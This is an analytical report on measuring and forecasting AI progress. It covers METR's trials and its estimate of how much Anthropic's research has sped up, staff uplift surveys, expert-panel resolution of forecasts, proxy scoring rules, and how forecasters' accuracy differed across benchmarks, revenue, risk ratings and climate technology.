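METR measured coding uplift directly in early 2025 with a randomised trial. According to Fortune, it recruited 16 software engineers who were experienced contributors to open-source projects. They submitted 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84, although the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

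METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, which correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals include a change of zero.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

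Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and two tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. The whole job takes 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, an uplift of 1.8. If the developer submits only the eight five-hour tasks, the trial will show no uplift.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers pickier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone is assigned the same tasks. Assigning tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that AI does best, but the assigned tasks would be less like the developers' real work.

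A trial of this kind becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because the developers who gain most from AI may stay out of the trial. A forecaster who predicted a large uplift could score badly as a result.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to work without AI. But respondents have to estimate how much slower they would be without it, and the developers in METR's first trial got that estimate badly wrong.

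The AI Futures Project reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's survey of its technical staff found a median coding uplift of 2. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report an average of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier.

It is unclear what an uplift of 4 means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one strict reading, in which AI helps as much as making every technical employee four times as fast at all their work, including meetings and thinking. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought an effect that large very unlikely. Staff may instead have been thinking of particular tasks. Someone who uses AI to write a useful script in an hour instead of a day might report an eightfold gain, even if they would never have written the script without AI.

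The developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimated uplift of 2 was actually about 1.3. Anthropic's staff use different tools and work on different problems, so their error could be larger or smaller.

The project's forecasters accept that staff probably overestimate the uplift, but argue that the growth in staff answers is still informative unless the bias has grown too. They track the uplift minus 1, which is the gain from using AI. It rose from 0.25 to 3, more than three doublings in seven months. But even a constant bias can distort this measure. If every answer was 1.5 times too high, the true uplift rose from 0.83 to 2.7, so the gain started below zero and has no doubling time. A constant bias of this kind would not change the doubling time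 of METR's time horizons.

The estimate of current uplift strongly affects the forecast. In August, Kokotajlo put it at 2 and expected the gain (uplift minus 1) to double every five months. For uplift to reach 20, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting from the staff's estimate of 4 would move the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.2, near METR's higher result, would move it to May 2029.

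### METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress

From August to October 2026, METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how much faster the company was progressing. METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about 15 employees and examining benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

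METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
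|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, including other companies' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and that METR's team was not unanimous about the overall estimate.

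The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio to that normal pace is about 1.5.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress can speed up for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but one researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

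Outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other companies speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that an acceleration is not clear from the public models alone but becomes much clearer when the unreleased ones are included.

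Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that this is close to her rough estimate of the labour uplift needed to sustain a doubling of overall progress. She puts that uplift at about 10, slightly above her range of four to nine, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The agreement only weakly supports METR's estimate, since METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

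### How the estimate moved the project's forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, five days after METR published, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of the doubling on a log scale gives a similar figure of 2^0.8, or 1.74.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The project therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. The median date in those futures was February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

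Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

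A result that a model considered very unlikely can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose forecasters give a 4% chance that AI has sped up progress by at least 1.7 times. Suppose also that METR would report a figure this high 80% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were not. After reading the report, they should raise their 4% to

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 14%.

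The 80% and 20% are invented, and someone who trusts METR's redacted evidence would choose figures that raise the answer. But keeping only the futures that match 1.7 treats a rough estimate as exact. At the bottom of METR's range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, and the same log-scale split attributes a speed-up of about 1.2 times to AI. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

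### AI 2027's grade on uplift

The project calculates that overall progress being 1.7 times as fast puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If better methods account for half of all progress, that would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast. A grader who compared the 1.7 directly with the 1.9 could wrongly conclude that reality was behind.

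In February the project had graded the same item "behind pace", mainly because it had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, when the scenario begins. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

The estimate of where uplift started can change a forecast's grade, even if the forecast and the gain during the year stay the same. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.1 to 1.3 in a year, and the true gain is 0.1. If uplift began at 1.1, it ends the year at 1.2, halfway along the predicted path. If graders later decide that it began at 1.0, it ends at 1.1, the scenario's starting value, and progress seems to be a full year behind.

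The lower grade was reasonable because the scenario's estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 was wrong. But that error concerns the level of uplift when the scenario was written, and it does not show that uplift then grew more slowly than the scenario predicted. Graders can report the errors in starting level and growth separately, as with the outdated revenue baseline in the 2025 survey.

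### How good a target it is

The overall speed-up of AI research bears more directly than any benchmark or revenue figure on whether AI progress will speed up further AI progress. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will replace accountants, since that also depends on employers adopting it. The speed-up in coding alone is easier to measure but is a less direct measure of this feedback loop.

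The main weakness of this target is measurement. Outsiders can run trials with programmers, but they depend on AI companies for evidence about research inside those companies, which have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible.

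Questions on this target could resolve quickly because a company can update its figures every few months, but it does not have to publish them. A forecast's score can also depend on which analysis the question specifies. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that Anthropic's progress would be at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The answer is yes on METR's main analysis of the index, which gives a Brier score of 0.64, but no on the analysis that includes other companies' models, which gives a score of 0.04.

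A workable question would specify the index, the models to include, the baseline period and who does the analysis. How much of the acceleration is due to AI should be a separate question, because the answer currently rests on judgement. The rules should also specify how to resolve the question if Anthropic redacts the figure or does not give METR access again.

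## Expert judgement as the outcome

The experts in this report have mostly been forecasters, whose predictions are checked against an outcome. Experts can also act as judges, whose later verdict is the outcome. The two roles are easy to confuse because the same people may play both. In 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast how far AI would progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 how far it actually progressed.

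In intersubjective resolution, the answer to a question is whatever a panel of people will say it is, so no outside measurement is needed. One reason to use it is that some outcomes are too broad for any single number. If AI proves famous theorems but still can't unload a dishwasher, no benchmark or revenue figure measures its overall progress, but a panel can at least give an opinion.

Other outcomes are too distant. Few forecasters will work hard for a prize they might collect in 2100. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that for some questions the prize is worthless even if the answer comes soon, because a forecaster who correctly predicts a global catastrophe may not survive to spend the money.

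### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

One solution is to score people immediately, using other people's forecasts in place of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome in the Brier score with a proxy, such as the average forecast of a crowd. If p is the stated probability and z is the proxy, the score is (p − z)². A forecaster who expects z to average m has an expected score of

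(p − m)² + the variance of z.

The forecaster can't change the variance, so the best answer is p = m. That answer is honest only if the forecaster also believes m. Someone who believes 30% but expects the crowd to say 40% does best to report 40%. Witkowski and colleagues prove that their rule is strictly proper only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average.

Their own proxy was an average forecast pushed away from 50%, so an average of 70% became 84%. They pushed it because people often hold different pieces of evidence. If several people lean the same way for different reasons, their combined evidence is stronger than the average suggests.

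One test used a year of data from the geopolitical tournament that Tetlock's team won. The task was to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs who had at least 60 questions in common. With 30 questions, scoring against real outcomes picked the better forecaster an estimated 82% of the time, and scoring against the proxy did so 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, because luck has a large effect on scores based on so few real outcomes.

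This is good evidence that a crowd's forecasts can help identify skill. We can learn little from it about incentives, because these forecasters were not trying to match the proxy.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to be careful and well informed should therefore research the question and give their best guess.

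Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can win with any shared answer, including a lazy one. In an example from the paper, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all agree. They would win the same prize if they all said zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious work and that careful researchers would reach the same figure.

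Rewarding forecasters for matching others' judgements also discourages them from using knowledge that they think others lack. Lehmann describes people who label a photograph and earn a reward when their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx" if the others are unlikely to know the species. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should assume that the other team knows about it too. The chance that they all miss it would be much higher if they all followed the same news.

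Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about outcomes less than a month away, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. Negative scores in the table mean smaller errors than the unscored group's average.

| How participants could win a bonus | Median error, best single guess | Median error, whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to the real outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
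| Being close to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By lottery, with no scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate in their single guesses as those who tried to match reality, and slightly less accurate in their ranges. Both groups did better than people who were not scored.

Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, calls these results very promising. But the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters, who were themselves competing for accuracy on real outcomes. The trial therefore did not test the situation that a question about 2100 creates, where two groups have only each other to predict. Lehmann finds the evidence for methods of this kind weak overall and recommends scoring against real outcomes wherever they are available.

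### LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's panel question differs from both methods because its judges will answer in 2030, after the event, when they will know things that no forecaster knew in 2025.

The question appeared in LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025: "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for what happened? *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints the scenarios in full. Parts of each scenario appear below, with the average share of the vote that experts predicted for it.

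| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new solutions | Rapid improvements, but no revolutions | Years of work takes days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by a person | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
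| Home robots | Load a dishwasher slowly, with occasional help | Do it as fast as most people, in any US home | Also fix the plumbing, anywhere in the world |
| Average predicted share | 28% | 49% | 23% |

A capability counts if any AI system can do the work as reliably as a professional and for no more than a professional's pay, even if nobody uses the system. Panellists must pick the closest scenario, so they would have to choose "slow" even if AI had not improved at all since 2025.

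In the first version of the paper, Murphy and colleagues presented the averages as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario, and compared this with the much bolder claims of AI companies' leaders.

### Why a vote share is not a probability

Suppose a forecaster is 51% sure that AI will transform the world by 2030 so unmistakably that every panellist will choose "rapid". The forecaster gives the other 49% to a future in which AI barely improves and nobody chooses "rapid". The forecaster therefore believes the vote for "rapid" will be either 100% or 0%. What should the forecaster answer?

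The most likely result is 100%. The average of the possible results is 51%, although the forecaster is certain that the vote will not be 51%. Whether 100% or 51% is the better answer depends on how the organisers score the forecast.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The Institute uses squared error, so the forecaster should say 51%. That answer equals the forecaster's probability of rapid progress only because the imagined panel is unanimous and always right.

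Real panels disagree and make mistakes. If q is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it anyway, then

expected share = qa + (1 − q)b.

Very different beliefs can therefore lie behind an answer of 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Chance of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
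|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 23% | 0% |

We also can't infer from the answer how likely "rapid" is to win the vote. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate and that the vote would split 28–49–23 would have given exactly the average answers while putting the chance of a "rapid" win at zero.

Two critics made this objection online soon after the paper came out. They also doubted that all the panellists had answered the question as written. The scenarios fill most of three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted giving a personal probability instead of a share of the vote. If the paper's writers could confuse the two, respondents partway through a long survey probably did too.

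The critics also complained that the original wording sometimes left out that "rapid" only had to be the best match of the three scenarios. One critic thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option, and suspected that calling it "slow" would make large advances seem like the minimum to expect.

The Institute's researchers defended the design by saying that they wanted a question they could score, since people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. They also trust the panel as a whole more than any one member. Even if a panellist will say "rapid" whatever happens, learning what that person expects everyone else to say is still useful. The question was also only one of 18, and the paper's main findings did not depend on it.

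These are fair reasons for asking about the panel's verdict, but they do not justify reporting the answers as probabilities, and the Institute accepted this. The corrected paper says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction did not change the data, so if some panellists predicted votes and others gave their own probabilities, the 23% is still an average of answers to two different questions.

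One of the critics proposed asking people first for their own probability for each scenario, and then for the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. Only the second number can be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later question on whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists comes close to the second half of this. A majority either will or will not agree, so the answer is a true probability and can be scored with the Brier score. However, the probability that the panel will agree AGI exists can differ from the probability that it does. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance, and thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of recognising it and no chance of declaring it by mistake, should answer 72%.

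### Shifting standards and shared errors

A panel can judge the scenarios as a whole, which no other target in this report allows, but its members must decide how much each part matters. The mathematical proofs AI produced in autumn 2026 already go beyond the slow scenario, in which scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human work. If home robots are still clumsy in 2030, a panellist who cares most about research might choose "rapid" and one who cares most about robots might choose "slow", even though they agree on every fact. A forecaster could therefore predict both research and robots perfectly and still mispredict the panel's vote.

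Judges' standards can also change, because people who have grown used to a capability may stop finding it impressive. The question's scenarios refer to the professionals, novels and songs of 2025, which is meant to prevent this, but judges will have to remember those standards after five more years of living with AI. Aaronson complains of the same habit in mathematicians who dismiss each new feat.

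The membership of the panel may change too. The first survey described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists, and the second gave 30% and 20%. The Institute promises to recruit a comparable panel if LEAP's make-up changes significantly. A modest change probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found few differences between different professions' forecasts. It could matter more which members lose interest and drop out, and a quota for economists would not correct for that.

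The Institute decided that no panel should settle one question, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies, with the VCR near the bottom and the rise of humans at the top. The survey calls this "inherently subjective" and says that nobody will resolve it, so the forecasts will never get a score. Instead, the Institute offered ten prizes of $200 for the most thoughtful explanations, which gives people a reason to think hard without treating a vote as the right answer.

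LEAP also uses judges for much narrower questions. If ride-hailing companies don't publish enough data to calculate how many trips are driverless, at least three outside experts will help settle the number. If a drug is disputed, a panel of at least five will decide by majority whether its developers made "significant use of AI techniques". The panel of mathematicians for the Millennium Prize question has a similar role. These judges apply a stated test to a particular case, which gives their general attitudes to AI less influence on the result.

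Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority of a panel of five will be right 94% of the time. If they all rely on the same source and so make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, however many judges there are.

Forecasters of AI progress have made large shared errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Here is how two invented forecasts would have scored against the real outcome and against the superforecasters' figure.

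| Forecast | Score against the outcome | Score against superforecasters' 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.00001 |

Scoring against other forecasters would have given a nearly perfect score to the person who was badly wrong and penalized the one who saw that the crowd was too cautious. This is a serious weakness in AI forecasting, where the crowd has often been too cautious.

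Judges who answer afterwards would not make that mistake, because the Olympiad result was public, but they can still share other errors. LEAP's scenarios count a capability if any AI system has it, even an unreleased one. Most panellists will be able to judge only public systems, so if companies' internal models are far ahead in 2030, the whole panel could err in the same direction.

### When one person or one company decides

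The 2022 tournament also asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so one person's judgement will settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from experts.

Naming a judge avoids any argument about who belongs on the panel, and one person's public statements are easy to check. But it also makes forecasters predict that person's quirks, which would partly cancel out on a panel. If AGI arrives in late 2029, Bostrom might use a stricter definition than most people, wait for more evidence, or not comment in time. The experts' 9% could mean an 18% chance of AGI and a 50% chance that Bostrom would say so, or a 10% chance of AGI and a 90% chance that he would say so.

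A company that rates its own models is a single judge with a stake in the result. In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked what risk levels OpenAI would report under its Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. At the time, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

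These ratings are attractive targets because OpenAI has access to its models before anyone else and runs tests that outsiders can't. But a rating reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as "high" for biological and chemical risk while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. A less cautious company could have chosen a lower rating from the same results. A high rating also obliges OpenAI to add safeguards before release, which takes time and money, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid one.

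OpenAI can also change the scale. In April 2025, a few months after the survey closed, it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, so that part of the question could never resolve as written. The same revision dropped the low and medium levels, which left no official way to tell whether a model had moved between them.

If a company stops rating models on a category before a question about that rating is scored, graders have no good option. They can cancel the question, which throws away the forecasts, or use the last published rating, which was "medium" for persuasion. Using the last rating would reward everyone who predicted no change, even though OpenAI had stopped rating newer models on persuasion. The question should say in advance what happens if the company drops a category, and name an outside body to apply the original definitions. That body would need access to the models,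 which only the company can grant.

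## How accuracy differs by target for the same forecasters

If one person forecasts AI revenue badly and another forecasts benchmark scores well, the difference could come from the targets or the people. Comparing the same group's forecasts across several kinds of outcome removes much of this ambiguity. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the clearest recent example, because its respondents forecast benchmark scores, OpenAI's risk ratings, company revenue and public opinion, all for the same date.

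### Benchmarks, risk ratings, revenue and public concern

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

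| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
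| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
| OpenAI rates a model medium or higher on cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI rates a model medium or higher on autonomy | Low | 65% chance | Yes | |
| OpenAI rates a model high or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium | 30% chance | Yes | |
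| OpenAI rates a model high or higher on persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | None, because OpenAI dropped the category | |

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and had a mixed record on everything else. The benchmark errors were smaller overall, but they also partly cancelled out because some forecasts were too low and others too high. Progress exceeded the median forecast by 20 percentage points on Cybench and 12.6 points on OSWorld, and fell 7.1 points short of it on SWE-bench Verified.

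The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3 and its high score, and their median forecast was roughly 10%. The rest answered afterwards, and their median was roughly 50%. Neither median was close to the actual result of 40.7%, but the median of all the answers was 40%. If AI Digest had closed the survey before the announcement, the FrontierMath forecast would have been the least accurate benchmark forecast in the table.

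The difference between targets is clearer in the forecasters' 80% ranges. Average coverage was 81% for the five benchmarks, close to the intended 80%, and 65% for revenue and public concern. The average across all seven questions was 77%, which looks like good calibration and makes the poor result on revenue easy to miss. Ranges were optional, though, and only about a third of the people who forecast revenue gave a valid one. The OSWorld figure also probably predates Epoch AI's correction of the score.

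Coverage, the share of forecasters' ranges that contain the result, can be high even when the median forecast is inaccurate. The median SWE-bench forecast was 7.1 points too high, but 87% of ranges contained the result because most forecasters had allowed for a lower score. Many had not seriously considered, however, that revenue could grow as fast as it did.

Respondents thought the risk ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy were more likely than not to rise, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a model could also be rated "high" for giving enough help to people with basic training.

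The three median probabilities that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. That average depends on a disputed decision to count the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as a "yes" in the final results. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to mark it "ambiguous" because OpenAI had revised its definitions. Without that question, the average is 0.14, which is respectable.

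Respondents underestimated revenue, which was 1.9 times the median forecast, and overestimated public concern, for which the median forecast was 3.2 times the result. They therefore did not consistently underestimate AI's effects on the world. The result for public concern is also imprecise, since 0.625% of a poll of 1,000 people is about six people. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

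A much smaller group on Metaculus, with 8 to 12 forecasters per question, made similar errors. It predicted 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% on Cybench, 70.8% on OSWorld and revenue of $16.3 billion. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting a best score of 85% in mid-2025 when the actual best was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project. The errors on SWE-bench and revenue were therefore not unique to the people AI Digest recruited, though the groups may overlap and the Metaculus forecasters answered the same questions.

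Even among people with similar views, individual results varied by target. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and on public concern, which rose less than most expected. Each overestimated progress on his worst question, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. A grader who used only RE-Bench would have concluded that Larsen and Kokotajlo expected too much progress, even though their high expectations served them well on Cybench.

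### Cotra's errors in two successive years

Cotra came third in the survey and reviewed her forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had registered them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and somewhat overestimated public concern. She greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion.

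Cotra calls this "the reverse of the conventional wisdom", which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. She suspects she made the conventional errors herself in earlier years but did not write down predictions clear enough to check.

Part of her revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. She expected revenue to grow about 3.8-fold, which would have given about $24 billion from the corrected start of $6.4 billion. That forecast would still have been too low, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. The large error did little harm to her ranking because most other respondents made it too.

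Her forecasts for the end of 2026, published in the same review, were too low for both capability and revenue. She soon judged her time-horizon forecast much too conservative. She expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's original problems, but the best score had reached 94% by September. She forecast combined annualised revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by the end of September. In her forecasts for the previous year, she had also underestimated revenue but had overestimated capability.

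A forecaster's bias on a target can therefore change within a year. Correcting Cotra's 2026 forecasts for her 2025 errors would have improved her revenue forecast but made her capability forecasts worse.

### AI progress and climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a much wider range of subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts in the fields they were asked about. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. These covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

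Four of the AI results were higher or earlier than most participants expected. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
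| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten. If the four results were independent, the chance of getting all of them would have been about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results were not independent, because better language models raise scores on all these tests. If all four had a single cause, they would count as roughly one piece of evidence and favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The experts still did better on AI, but how much better depends on how strongly the four results were correlated.

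Participants instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

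Superforecasters allow a better comparison of targets than experts do, because they answered questions on both AI and climate, while the AI experts and climate experts are mostly different people. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general tendency to expect little change can't explain both errors. Adjusting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have made the climate forecasts worse.

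Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who saw only that overall result would have had no reason to trust the experts more about AI, even though the experts had given what happened more than twice the probability that superforecasters did.

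Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat the simple baselines, but taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" baseline and no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

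The baselines did well partly because the targets in this tournament changed slowly. A forecast of "no change" would have been very inaccurate for AI companies' revenue in 2025.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run results would show whose views about long-run risks to trust. Participants had also estimated the chances of catastrophes by 2100. If the most accurate quarter of them had given much higher or lower chances than everyone else, that would have been a reason to move towards their view.

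The researchers divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy, compared each group's median estimate of each risk, and found no pattern linking accuracy to those estimates. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who worry about AI causing a catastrophe nor people who dismiss the idea can claim a better short-run record in this tournament.

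A score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, however, and noise hides real links. If r is the true correlation between forecasting skill and a belief about risk, the correlation we should expect to see is

r × √(reliability of the accuracy score),

where reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects skill and not luck. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and reliability is 0.25. The expected correlation is then 0.15. With 169 people, that is right at the edge of statistical significance, so a study of this size would miss the link about half the time. If the true correlation were 0.7, the expected figure would be 0.35, and the study would almost certainly find it.

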